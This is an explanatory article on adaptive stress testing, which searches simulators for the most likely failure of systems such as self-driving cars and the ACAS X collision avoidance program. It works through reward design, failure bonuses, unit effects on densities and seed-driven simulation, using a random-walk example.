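# Adaptive stress testing: searching a simulator for the most likely failure

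## The problem of finding likely failures in simulation

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding how an automated system, such as the software that drives a car or warns a pilot, is most likely to fail. In a simulation, a search program controls events that would normally be random, such as a gust of wind, an error in a sensor reading, or the next move of another vehicle. It looks for the most probable sequence of these events that ends in a failure, such as a collision.

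*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015), presented at an avionics conference in Prague, used the method to look for failures in a prototype aircraft collision avoidance program. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) published the full journal account, *Adaptive Stress Testing*. Engineers still use the formulation, most recently for ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

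### The parts of a simulated test

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) studies a self-driving car approaching a four-way intersection at the same time as a second car. The *simulator*, a driving program called HighwayEnv, runs the scene one time step at a time and tracks both cars' positions and speeds. The *system under test* is the self-driving car's control program, which runs inside the simulator. At each step, the control program receives a reading of the other car's relative position and velocity and responds with an acceleration along a fixed route. A run lasts 24 time steps and contains 23 such readings and responses. The run counts as a failure if the distance between the cars falls to zero.

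The simulator adds a random error to each of the four numbers in a reading. Each error is a *disturbance*, which is any random quantity that can influence what happens in the simulation. Lee and colleagues use the term broadly enough to include wind and the decisions of pedestrians and other drivers. The *disturbance model* is the probability distribution that gives the likelihood of each disturbance in a given state. Engineers base it on expert knowledge or fit it to data. For the intersection, Wang and colleagues used a bell curve centred on zero, which makes small errors common and large ones rare.

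A *path* is the sequence of states and disturbances in one run, from start to end. If the disturbances at different steps are independent, the likelihood of a path is just the product of the likelihoods at each step:

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

where s is the state at a step and x the disturbance. This product can behave in ways that are not obvious. With a bell curve it shrinks with the sum of the squared errors. Take one sensor channel and measure its errors in standard deviations. A path with a single error of size four, and no other errors, has a likelihood e⁻⁸ times that of an error-free path. A path with ten errors of size one has a factor of e⁻⁵. So the ten small errors together are about 20 times as likely as the one big one, and if they all push the same way they may do just as much harm. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe something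 similar in camera software: misclassifying an object in one frame may not matter much, while misclassifying it over several frames in a row can be dangerous.

### What random simulation costs

The obvious way to look for collisions is Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the simulator repeatedly with disturbances drawn at random from the disturbance model. If each run fails with probability p, it takes 1/p runs on average to get the first failure, or a million runs when p = 10⁻⁶.

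If the probability p of a failure in each run is 10⁻⁶, the chance of seeing no failures in a million runs is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. For a 95 percent chance of at least one failure, the tester needs roughly three million runs. Estimating p accurately takes even more, because the relative error of the estimate is about one over the square root of the number of failures seen. An error of 10 percent requires around 100 failures, or 100 million runs, which at one second each would take a little over three years of computing. In general, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to one over the failure probability, as stated in *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026).

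Wang and colleagues did this count for the intersection, separately for each road the second car might come from. It took three weeks on a dedicated computer cluster.

| Second car comes from | Runs | Collisions | Runs per collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South (same road as the tested car) | 707,200,000 | 1,028 | about 688,000 |
| West | 50,000,000 | 1,083 | about 46,000 |
| East | 11,000,000 | 1,017 | about 11,000 |
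| North | 2,500,000 | 1,892 | about 1,300 |

This was an easy case, with two cars, 24 time steps, and sensor noise that the researchers had set to produce a reasonable failure rate. A finished product fails less often, and its simulator usually takes longer per run. Monte Carlo testing found no failures in the commercial trucking software studied in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Testing on real roads is even less practical. Liu and Feng estimate that evaluating a self-driving car takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and they point out that each safety improvement makes the remaining dangerous events rarer and so harder to learn from.

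Trying every possibility is also impractical, because even if each reading could be wrong in only ten ways, 23 readings would allow 10²³ sequences.

Much of the inefficiency of Monte Carlo simulation comes from running each simulation independently. If the two cars narrowly miss each other in one run, that result has no effect on which disturbances are sampled in the next. Adaptive stress testing is called "adaptive" because it uses the results of earlier runs to decide which disturbances to try next.

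### Any failure, the likeliest failure, or the total risk

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks that people may mean by "testing for failures". Below, x is a whole sequence of disturbances and p(x) is its likelihood.

- Falsification: find any x that makes the system violate its safety requirement.
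- Most-likely failure analysis: among all the x that make it violate the requirement, find the one with the highest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: compute the total probability, under the disturbance model, that a run violates the requirement.

Suppose that exactly four sequences of sensor errors lead to a collision at the intersection, with probabilities of 4, 3, 2.9 and 0.1 in ten million. A falsification tool succeeds if it returns any of them, even the least likely. Adaptive stress testing aims to find the most likely one, which has probability 4 in ten million. Failure probability estimation should return the sum of all four, which is one in a million.

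Searching for just any failure isn't very useful, because in many settings one always exists. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. No control program could avoid that crash, so finding it in a simulator tells the designer almost nothing about the control program. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* (2020) starts from the same premise, that nobody can build a car that avoids every possible accident, and concludes that designers should look for the likely failures. A designer can act on a collision that needs only ten slightly wrong readings, but it's much less clear what to do about one that needs another driver to aim at the car.

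The total probability of failure also matters, especially for certification, but a figure of one in a million doesn't by itself show an engineer what went wrong. The engineer can see that by replaying a failure path step by step. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) adds another reason to look for the most likely failure, which is that its probability is an upper bound on the probability of each other failure.

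That bound applies to each failure path separately, not to their sum. If a thousand different paths lead to a collision and each has a probability of one in ten million, the total risk is one in ten thousand, a thousand times the bound. When disturbances are continuous, as sensor errors are, p(x) is a probability density, so its highest value isn't a probability. The search can also miss failures. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods, including adaptive stress testing, tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. In the example with four sequences, the designer might fix the cause of the most likely collision and never learn of the next one, which is nearly as likely and may have an unrelated cause.

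"Likely" means likely under the disturbance model. Koren and colleagues note that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene. If the model gives head-on swerves a high probability, the search will return failures that involve them.

### Searching is not proving

Formal verification can find a failure in a system if one exists and otherwise prove that there is none. Engineers describe the system mathematically, then either check all of its possible behaviour or prove a theorem about it. Corso and colleagues call such methods white-box because they use knowledge of the system's internals. Considering every possible execution quickly becomes unmanageable for a large program in a complicated world, so in practice, Lee and colleagues write, people often simplify the model or verify only parts of the system. The proof then covers only the simplified model or the parts that were verified.

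Adaptive stress testing treats the system under test as a *black box*, a program that the search can run but whose code and internal state it cannot read. It therefore works on large software, including software whose owner won't share the source. The tradeoff is that it cannot prove that failures are absent. If the search ends without finding a collision, we can't tell whether no collision was reachable from that starting position or the search missed one.

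A search that finds no failure is less informative about the failure rate than a batch of random runs that finds none. After three million Monte Carlo runs without a failure, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a million, because those runs are a fair sample from the disturbance model. Runs steered towards failure are not a fair sample, so three million of them without a failure don't by themselves justify any such figure. An overview of the field by the Stanford AI Lab lists as an unsolved problem how confident we can be that a system is safe when a search has found nothing.

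### The search as a Markov decision process

Choosing 23 sensor errors so that two cars collide takes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. The standard mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which choices lead to good results, has many algorithms for solving these processes.

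Sutton and Barto (2018) give the textbook account of Markov decision processes in *Reinforcement Learning*. A decision maker, called the *agent*, sees the current *state* and picks an *action*. The process then moves to a new state (the *transition*), and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one run, and the agent tries to maximize the expected return. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

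In adaptive stress testing, the agent is the adversary that tries to make the self-driving car crash, not the car itself. At each time step in the intersection example, the state consists of the positions and speeds of both cars, along with anything the control program has stored, such as a running estimate of the other car's speed. The adversary observes the state and chooses an action, which is a disturbance such as an error that makes the other car seem farther away than it is. In the transition, the simulator adds the error to the reading and passes it to the control program, which sets an acceleration, and then the simulator moves both cars. The simulator returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether the cars have collided, and the reward depends on both. This repeats until the cars collide or time runs out.

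So the tested program ends up in the agent's environment, along with the road and the other car. This follows from Sutton and Barto's rule for drawing the line: whatever the agent cannot change at will lies outside it. The searcher can corrupt what the control program receives but has no say in how it responds. (The word "environment" is a trap for anyone who reads the papers. Corso and colleagues, like most writers on safety testing, use it for the world around the tested system, without the system itself.)

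In a Monte Carlo run, the disturbance model produces the errors, but in adaptive stress testing the searcher chooses them. Once it has chosen every random quantity in a step, the next state is fully determined. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the second driver also behaves randomly, so a searcher would have to choose that driver's behaviour too to determine the next state. The disturbance model is needed only to score the searcher's choices. Without that score, the searcher could blind the car with enormous errors.

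This formulation lets the search build on partial success. If some early errors bring the cars close together, the search can keep those errors and vary the later ones. A method that treats all 23 errors as one long list of numbers has no natural way to do this. Lee and colleagues emphasize this difference when comparing their approach with earlier falsification tools.

Some simulators don't let the searcher see the state or set the disturbances directly. For the aircraft program, Lee and colleagues had the searcher choose random seeds instead. The reward has to rank any collision above any safe run, however likely the safe run is, and rank more likely collisions above less likely ones.

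## A random walk worked by hand: from the goal to the reward

Lee and colleagues write the goal of adaptive stress testing as a constrained optimization problem. For a run of n steps, with states s and disturbances x:

maximize p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁)

subject to sₙ ∈ E

E is the set of failure states, such as all the states in which two cars touch. A run stops when it reaches a failure state or a time limit, so n can differ between runs.

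Reinforcement learning algorithms can't be applied to the problem in this form, because they maximize a sum of rewards and the formula has a product and a constraint. Lee and colleagues therefore designed a reward that should lead to the same answer. Whether it does depends on a few constants, and a small example shows why.

A walker starts at 0 on a line. At each step it moves by −1 with probability 0.1, stays put with probability 0.8, or moves by +1 with probability 0.1. The walker fails if it reaches 2 or −2 within four steps. Each step is a disturbance, and the three probabilities are the disturbance model. (The system under test is trivial here, since the walker does nothing to correct its course.) There are only 81 possible sequences of four steps, so we can list every way to fail:

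| How the walker fails | Steps taken | Number of paths | Probability of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two steps the same way | 2 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| The same, with one pause | 3 | 4 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| The same, with two pauses | 4 | 6 | 0.0064 | 0.0384 |
| Three steps one way, one the other | 4 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| All failures | | 16 | | 0.0908 |

The constrained problem has two solutions, walking straight to 2 and walking straight to −2, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A correct reward has to give these paths the highest return.

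### From a product to a sum

The log of a product is the sum of the logs, and a larger number always has a larger log, so the path with the highest product of probabilities also has the highest sum of log probabilities. If the searcher receives a reward of log p(x | s) at each step, its rewards add up to the log-likelihood of the path. For the straight walk to 2, the total is 2 × log 0.1 = −4.605, using natural logs. Each pause lowers the total by 0.223.

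The constraint becomes a reward at the end of the run. In full, Lee and colleagues give the searcher:

- R_E, the failure bonus, if the run ends in failure;
- −d if the run ends without failure, where d is the miss distance;
- log p(x | s) at every step before the end.

R_E is a constant that is zero or greater, so all failures earn the same bonus and a violent collision counts no more than a light one. The user defines the miss distance d, which measures closeness to failure. For the walker, we can use the distance from the final position to the nearer of 2 and −2. When the user has no such measure, Lee and colleagues replace −d with a large negative constant.

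*Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, uses an earlier version of the reward. At each step, the reward is the log of the product of two probabilities, that of the disturbance and that of the next state given the disturbance. The second probability covers any randomness that the searcher doesn't control. If the disturbances fully determine the next state, this probability equals one and drops out.

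Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ for some γ slightly below one. Lee and colleagues set γ to 1 so that the sum of the rewards is the log-likelihood of the path. Since log-probabilities are negative, discounting reduces the penalty for an unlikely disturbance the later it comes. For the walker, once γ drops below about 0.95, the failing path with the highest discounted sum is to stand still twice and then walk to 2, although its probability is 0.0064, compared with 0.01 for the most likely failing path. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues used γ = 0.99 when they trained a neural network as the searcher. That value would be harmless over four steps, but over a hundred it gives the last disturbance 37 percent of the weight of the first.

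### How big the failure bonus has to be

The walker's most likely path is to stand still for four steps, which has probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41 and log probability −0.893. The walker ends two steps from failure, so the return is −0.893 − 2 = −2.893. Walking straight to 2 has a return of −4.605 plus the bonus.

With no bonus, then, standing still earns the highest return. A failure earns more only if the bonus exceeds 4.605 − 2.893, or about 1.71. If the bonus is smaller, even a perfect search will return a run in which nothing happens.

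The general condition has the same form. Write L for the log-likelihood of the most likely failure path, and for each path without failure take its log-likelihood minus its miss distance. The bonus must satisfy

R_E > (highest value of log-likelihood − d among paths without failure) − L

This guarantees that the single best path is the most likely failure. Ranking every failure above every safe run takes a larger bonus. The walker's least likely failures have probability 0.0001, with a log of −9.210, so they outrank standing still only if the bonus exceeds 6.32. With a bell curve as the disturbance model, no finite bonus is large enough for every failure, because the curve has no least likely disturbance. This limitation isn't serious, because the search only needs to find the best path, not rank the others.

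The tester doesn't know L in advance, because L is what the search is trying to find. If the disturbances are discrete, the tester can choose a large enough bonus without it. Let p_min be the smallest probability in the disturbance model. No path of at most n steps has a log-likelihood below n × log p_min, and no safe run has a return above zero, so any bonus larger than −n × log p_min works. For the walker, this threshold is 9.21, which is higher than necessary but easy to compute. With continuous disturbances, the tester can set the bonus using the log-likelihood of any failure the search has already found, because the most likely failure is at least as likely as that one.

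In *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, a Stanford master's thesis, Moss (2021) gives the standard reward and notes that R_E is generally 0. That choice gives the wrong answer with the walker, but it can work when miss distances are large numbers. In the aircraft tests by Lee and colleagues, a failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The miss distance was the straight-line distance between them at their closest point, so it is at least 100 feet in any run without a failure. If the reward counts feet, every safe run loses at least 100 points, a heavy penalty next to the log-likelihood of about −40 for one of the failures they describe. If it counts kilometres, the smallest loss is 0.03 points, and the reward has to rely on the bonus to make failures score higher than safe runs.

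(That miss distance also isn't perfectly in step with the definition of failure. Two aircraft that pass at the same altitude 450 feet apart have failed, while one that passes 150 feet directly above the other has not, though it came closer.)

Lee and colleagues write that the difference between R_E and −d must be "sufficiently large", but the derivation next to that remark obscures the condition. They start correctly, from the sum of the log-likelihoods plus the bonus or minus the miss distance. In the last line, they replace the sum of logs with the product of the likelihoods and leave the other terms unchanged, citing the "convexity" of the logarithm. The logarithm is concave, and the property they need is that it always increases. Even that property doesn't justify the step, because replacing a log with the number itself can change which total is largest when the sum includes other terms.

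With a bonus of 1, the two lines rank the walker's failure and standing still differently. In the sum of logs, failure returns −4.605 + 1 = −3.605 and standing still returns −2.893, so standing still wins. In the last line, failure scores 0.01 + 1 = 1.01 and standing still scores 0.41 − 2 = −1.59, so failure wins. Failure would win there even without the bonus, since 0.01 is greater than −1.59, so the last line alone would suggest that the walker needs no bonus. Both lines rank failing paths in the same order, because those paths all receive the same bonus and the sum of logs orders them as the product does. Whether a failing path ranks above a safe one depends on the condition above.

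An overview by the Stanford AI Lab describes a piecewise objective that avoids these constants. The searcher minimizes a score, which is the ordinary cost, such as the miss distance, for a run without failure and minus the run's probability for a run with one. The walker's best failure scores −0.01 and standing still scores 2. As long as the cost of a safe run is never negative, every failure scores lower than every safe run. The overview adds that a weighted version, cost minus λ times the probability, may be easier to optimize. For the walker, however, any λ above about 5 makes standing still the best choice again.

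### Infinite penalties and the general form

Koren and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on the formulation, give a more general reward:

- 0 if the run reaches a failure;
- −α − β f(s) if time runs out without one;
- −g(a) − η h(s) at every other step.

Here a is the disturbance and g(a) is the penalty for it. The constant α is the penalty for not failing. The functions f and h are optional hints, f at the end of the run and h at each step, with weights β and η. Giving zero for a failure and −α for a safe run is equivalent to giving α for a failure and zero for a safe run. Every run ends exactly once, so the change adds α to every return and leaves their order the same.

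According to the same paper, the original aircraft study of 2015 set α to infinity and used no hints. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, also give a reward of minus infinity for not failing, and argue that the path with the highest return then solves the constrained problem. They are right, because every safe path scores minus infinity and every failing path scores its log-likelihood. This also means nobody has to work out how large a bonus should be.

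That path is hard to find. If the walker's first step is +1 and the remaining three are random, it fails 24.6 percent of the time. If it stays put first, it fails only 5.2 percent of the time. A learning algorithm should therefore favor +1. But most such algorithms compare choices by their average return, and an average that includes even one value of minus infinity is itself minus infinity, so both first steps score the same. With a finite penalty of 10,000, the average penalties are about 7,540 and 9,480, so the algorithm can tell the two steps apart.

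In practice the infinity is usually a large number. Koren and colleagues say so in their 2019 study of a car approaching a pedestrian crosswalk, where the penalty for a run without a collision was 10,000 plus 1,000 times the final distance between the car and the pedestrian. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) likewise makes both constants very large, so that the searcher first finds a failure and then looks for more likely ones.

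The table gives the walker's returns under four versions of the reward. The last version uses the crosswalk constants, with one unit of distance per step.

| Reward | Stand still | Step to 1 and stop there | Walk to 2 (failure) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miss distance, bonus 0 | −2.893 | −3.972 | −4.605 |
| Miss distance, bonus 10 | −2.893 | −3.972 | 5.395 |
| Minus infinity for not failing | −∞ | −∞ | −4.605 |
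| Penalty 10,000 + 1,000 × miss distance | −12,000.9 | −11,003.0 | −4.605 |

All but the first give the failure the highest score. Lee and colleagues include the miss distance partly to speed up the search by distinguishing near misses from wide ones. But with a bonus of 10, a near miss scores worse than standing still, because a step towards failure reduces the miss distance by only 1 and lowers the log-likelihood by 2.08 more than staying put does. The miss distance guides the walker towards failure only if each unit counts for more than 2.08 points, and with the crosswalk constants each unit counts for 1,000.

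Such large constants also make it hard for an algorithm that learns from averages to distinguish the best failure from the second best. The two differ by 0.223, which is tiny next to the swings of 10,000 between runs that fail and runs that don't.

### The sign of the action reward

The general form has a sign error as printed, so anyone who programs it exactly will get the wrong search. In the 2020 formulation paper, Koren and colleagues recommend that g(a) be proportional to log P(a). But the reward subtracts g(a), so the searcher would receive −log P(a), which is larger for less likely disturbances. They repeat the mistake in the accompanying text, where they describe the reward as proportional to the negative log-likelihood and say that this promotes likely actions.

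The walker would then earn +4.605 for the straight path to 2 and +9.210 for a path that first steps the wrong way, so the searcher would return one of the four least likely of the sixteen failures. Setting g(a) to −log P(a) fixes this because the two minus signs cancel.

The paper's examples don't settle the matter. The pole-balancing and aircraft examples both use the log-probability as g, which has the wrong sign. The crosswalk example uses a distance that grows as a disturbance becomes less likely, which has the right sign, but it lists α and β as negative numbers. The formula already subtracts them, so a run without a collision would earn at least 100,000 points. These look like errors in the write-up rather than in the method. The papers on the crosswalk and on image-based controllers print the signs correctly.

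### Hints at every step

Koren and colleagues leave out the hints when they argue that the general reward finds the most likely failure. The end-of-run hint f is fairly safe because it applies only to runs without a failure, so it can't change how the failures rank. The per-step hint h also applies to runs that go on to fail, so it can change which failure gets the highest reward.

Suppose a tester encourages the walker to spend time near the edge by adding η to the reward for every step it takes from position 1 or −1. Walking straight to 2 includes one such step. Walking to 1, pausing there twice and then going on to 2 includes three. The two pauses lower the log-likelihood by 0.446 and add 2η to the reward, so the path with pauses scores higher once η exceeds 0.223. The search then returns a failure whose probability is 0.0064 instead of the most likely one, whose probability is 0.01. Increasing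 the failure bonus cannot fix this, because both paths end in failure and receive the same bonus.

The tester can give hints at each step without this side effect by rewarding progress, meaning the amount by which a step reduces the distance to failure. A step in the wrong direction earns a negative reward. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving the starting distance minus the final distance. This total is 2 − 0 = 2 for every failing path of the walker, so the order of the failures stays the same. Reinforcement learning researchers call this potential-based shaping. It requires either no discount or a hint adjusted to match the discount.

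Some changes to the reward are meant to move the optimum. In *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2019) added information about the driving domain to the reward and found a more varied and relevant set of failures at a pedestrian crosswalk than the standard reward produced. This helps a designer whose searches keep finding the same crash. But the best path under the new reward may not be the most likely failure.

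### One path against all of them

Koren and colleagues derive a bound from the most likely failure, but it limits only the probability of each individual path. For the walker, the bound is 0.01, while the total probability of failure is 0.0908, about nine times as high.

*Policy Validation*, a chapter in a 2022 MIT Press textbook, computes the probability of a path by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. To compute the probability of a collision, it scores each path 1 if it has a collision and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores over all paths, weighted by path probability. For the walker, that average is the sum in the last row of the first table.

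The gap widens as runs get longer. If the walker has 40 steps instead of four, its most likely failing path is still to walk straight to 2 or −2, with probability 0.01. But a huge number of slower paths now also end in failure, and the total probability of failure is 0.89. A tester who took 0.01 as a ceiling on the risk would be wrong by a factor of almost 90. The probability of the most likely path is instead a floor, since the total can't be smaller than any one of its parts. If the tester knows the number of failing paths, multiplying it by that probability gives a true ceiling, which is 0.16 for the four-step walker. More realistic simulators usually have too many paths for this ceiling to be useful.

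The most likely path may not be typical. On that path the walker fails at step 2, but only 22 percent of its failures happen that early, and 43 percent happen at step 4. Each slower path is less likely than the direct one, but there are more of them. A safeguard against two consecutive steps in the same direction would prevent the most likely failure but miss many of the failures in which the walker pauses between those steps.

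We can describe all the failures together by how likely each path is given that the run fails. For the walker, we divide every entry by 0.0908, and each of the two direct paths then accounts for 11 percent of failures. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) treat estimating this distribution as a Bayesian inference problem. Their method uses gradients, which describe how a path changes when the disturbances change slightly, and computes them by automatic differentiation through the system model. This requires more access to the system than a black box allows.

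### Densities and units

The walker's steps have probabilities, which can't exceed one, so an extra step never makes a path more likely. Sensor errors, gusts of wind and accelerations are continuous, so the disturbance model gives them a probability density instead. A density can exceed one, and its value depends on the unit of measurement.

Suppose a sensor's error follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The density at the centre is 3.99 per metre, and its log is +1.38, so the searcher would gain 1.38 points for every step on which the sensor makes no error. Measured in centimetres, the same curve has a standard deviation of 10 and a central density of 0.0399 per centimetre. The log of that is −3.22, so the searcher would lose 3.22 points for each of the same steps. Changing the unit lowers every step's score by 4.61, the log of 100, even though the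 physical error is the same.

If all failing paths have the same number of steps, this doesn't matter, because the change of unit shifts all their scores equally. When lengths differ, it can change which failure wins. Give the walker continuous steps that follow this bell curve, and let it fail when it gets 0.4 metres from its starting point, again within four steps. For any given number of steps, the likeliest way to cover the distance is to make them all equal, since the likelihood falls with the sum of the squares. Here are the scores in three units:

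| Steps to failure | Length of each step | Score in metres | Score in centimetres | Score in millimetres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 m | −6.62 | −11.22 | **−13.52** |
| 2 | 0.2 m | −1.23 | **−10.44** | −15.05 |
| 3 | 0.133 m | 1.48 | −12.33 | −19.24 |
| 4 | 0.1 m | **3.53** | −14.89 | −24.10 |

In metres, the "most likely failure" is a gradual drift over four steps. In centimetres it is two large steps, and in millimetres it is one jump of four standard deviations. An engineer would draw quite different lessons from these failures, although they differ only because of the unit set in a configuration file.

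No unit is correct. A two-step path's density is in m⁻² and a four-step path's is in m⁻⁴, so the two can't be compared directly. To get probabilities, the tester has to say how closely a run must follow a path to count as the same failure. A tolerance of one centimetre at each step multiplies the density by roughly one centimetre for every step, which gives the same ranking as measuring in centimetres. A finer tolerance penalizes long paths more heavily. Choosing a unit therefore amounts to choosing a tolerance, though testers usually don't notice.

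The bonus needed for a failure to score highest also depends on the unit. If the continuous walker's steps and miss distance are both in metres, the bonus must exceed about 1.6. If they are in centimetres, no bonus is needed.

One remedy is to subtract the log of the highest density from the score at each step. A perfect reading then scores zero in any unit, and an error of z standard deviations scores −z²/2. The continuous walker's best failure becomes the four-step drift, whether it measures in metres or millimetres. The distance-based stand-in for likelihood in the crosswalk studies has the same advantage. But waiting no longer lowers the score, so the tester can't distinguish a failure that happens soon from one that needs a long uneventful stretch first. For the original walker, going straight to 2 would tie with pausing twice on the way, although going straight there is more than one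 and a half times as likely.

The length of the time step causes a related problem. In their 2021 study, Koren and colleagues simulated the same five-second crosswalk scene as 10 steps of half a second and as 50 steps of a tenth of a second. To carry a failure from the coarse simulator to the fine one, they repeated each disturbance five times. The reward, as printed in the paper, treats each repetition as an independent draw. If both simulators use the same disturbance model for a single step, a sensor error of two standard deviations held for half a second lowers the reward by 2 points in the coarse simulator and 10 points in the fine one, relative to a perfect reading. In reality, a sensor that is wrong at one moment is often still wrong a tenth of a second later, so the fine simulator exaggerates how unlikely the error is. Koren and colleagues measure their search methods by how many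 simulation steps they need to find a failure. They list final rewards only for runs in the fine simulator, so they never compare scores across the two time steps.

Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one aircraft encounter they found, which ends in a near mid-air collision after 36 seconds. They call this an unnormalized measure of likelihood, so it doesn't mean that one encounter in 190 million billion goes this way. If the density includes a vertical speed drawn once a second, expressing that speed in feet per second instead of feet per minute would change the density by a factor of 60 for every second of flight, or about 10⁶⁴ over the 36 seconds.

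## An aircraft collision avoidance program supplied as a binary: choosing random seeds

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X, warns a large aircraft's pilots when another aircraft may come too close. It issues a *resolution advisory*, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The advisory tells the pilot what vertical speed to hold, such as a climb of 1,500 feet per minute. When two equipped aircraft meet, their systems exchange messages so that they don't send both pilots in the same vertical direction. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace an older system called TCAS. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes before a standards body accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

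The FAA supplied these prototypes as binaries, meaning compiled machine code without the source. The testers could start the program and advance it one step at a time, but they couldn't read or set the internal state it kept between steps. That state affects its advice. The system estimates the other aircraft's vertical speed from a series of altitude readings, each rounded to 25 feet, so two moments with identical positions and speeds can produce different advisories if the earlier readings differed.

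Because the program is supplied as a binary, the searcher can't see the full state, which a Markov decision process requires, and it can't return the program to an earlier state to try a different disturbance. Lee and colleagues solved both problems by having the searcher choose random seeds.

### The simulated encounter

The simulator built around the binary runs for at most 50 one-second steps. Each two-aircraft encounter starts from positions, speeds and headings drawn from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory fitted to radar records of US airspace. This starting point stays fixed throughout the search, so the likelihood of a path covers only what happens after the start. For three-aircraft encounters, the simulator spaces the aircraft evenly around a circle and points them at its centre, which they would reach after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened.

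Each aircraft's sensors measure its own altitude, vertical speed and heading, along with the distance, direction and relative altitude of the others. The simulator adds no noise to these measurements.

Each pilot's intended course consists of a forward acceleration, a vertical speed and a turn rate, which the Lincoln Laboratory model generates at random. When an advisory arrives, the pilot keeps to the intended course for five seconds and then obeys perfectly. If the system later strengthens or reverses the advisory, the pilot follows the old one for another three seconds before switching.

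The pilots' own commands are the only random part of the simulation. Once a pilot starts obeying an advisory, the vertical command is fixed, but turns and forward acceleration remain random. During the first five seconds, the vertical command is random too. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute loses 125 feet in that time, more than the 100 feet of vertical separation that defines a near mid-air collision.

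A search can find only failures that the random parts of a simulation can cause. This simulation had perfect sensors and pilots who responded on time, so the search could not find a near-collision caused by a bad altitude reading or by a pilot who took eight seconds to respond. Lee and colleagues mention making the sensors and pilot responses random as possible extensions.

### Driving a simulator with seeds

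Computers usually produce random numbers with a pseudorandom generator, a program that computes a sequence of random-looking numbers. A starting value, the *seed*, determines the whole sequence, so two runs from the same seed produce the same numbers.

In the seed-action simulator of Lee and colleagues, the searcher supplies a new seed at every time step. The simulator has three functions:

- Initialize puts the simulator into a fixed starting state.
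- Step takes a seed and advances the simulation by one time step.
- IsTerminal reports whether the run has ended.

Inside Step, the simulator sets its random number generator to the given seed and draws a disturbance from the disturbance model. It calculates the likelihood of that disturbance, whether the current state is a failure, and the current miss distance. It then moves to the next state and returns those three results. The searcher does not receive the disturbance or the state, but the three results are enough to compute the reward.

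The random walker from the previous section, which fails if it reaches 2 or −2 within four steps, can illustrate this if we add a small system under test. The system is a safeguard that cancels any attempted step in the same direction as the previous attempt. It stores the last attempt in memory that the searcher can't read.

Suppose the generator draws a number between 0 and 1 at each step. Below 0.1 the walker tries to move by −1, from 0.9 upwards it tries to move by +1, and otherwise it pauses. Suppose also that seed 17 gives the number 0.95 and seed 42 gives 0.40. The searcher calls Initialize and then tries the seeds 17, 42 and 17:

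| Call | Hidden: position before | Hidden: disturbance | Returned: likelihood | Returned: failure | Returned: miss distance | Hidden: position after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step(17) | 0 | +1 | 0.1 | no | 2 | 1 |
| Step(42) | 1 | pause | 0.8 | no | 1 | 1 |
| Step(17) | 1 | +1 | 0.1 | no | 1 | 2 |
| Step(any seed) | 2 | not used | not used | yes | 0 | run over |

Step reports on the state before the move, so although IsTerminal returns true after the third call, a fourth call is needed to collect the failure flag. The rewards add up to log 0.1 + log 0.8 + log 0.1 = −4.828, plus the failure bonus. This path and its mirror image are the two most likely failure paths now that the safeguard blocks the direct walk to 2.

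### The list of seeds as the state

To try a different third seed, the searcher first calls Initialize, then Step(17), then Step(42). Replaying these seeds returns the walker to position 1 and restores the record of a pause in the safeguard's hidden memory, without the searcher reading that memory. The same procedure works for ACAS X, whose altitude estimates return to their earlier values because the program has received the same readings in the same order.

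The list of seeds so far can serve as the state in the Markov decision process. The starting state is fixed and each seed determines what happens next, so the list determines the simulator's full state, including the hidden parts. The list and the next seed together determine the next reward, so the process has the Markov property, even though the simulator doesn't appear to have it from outside.

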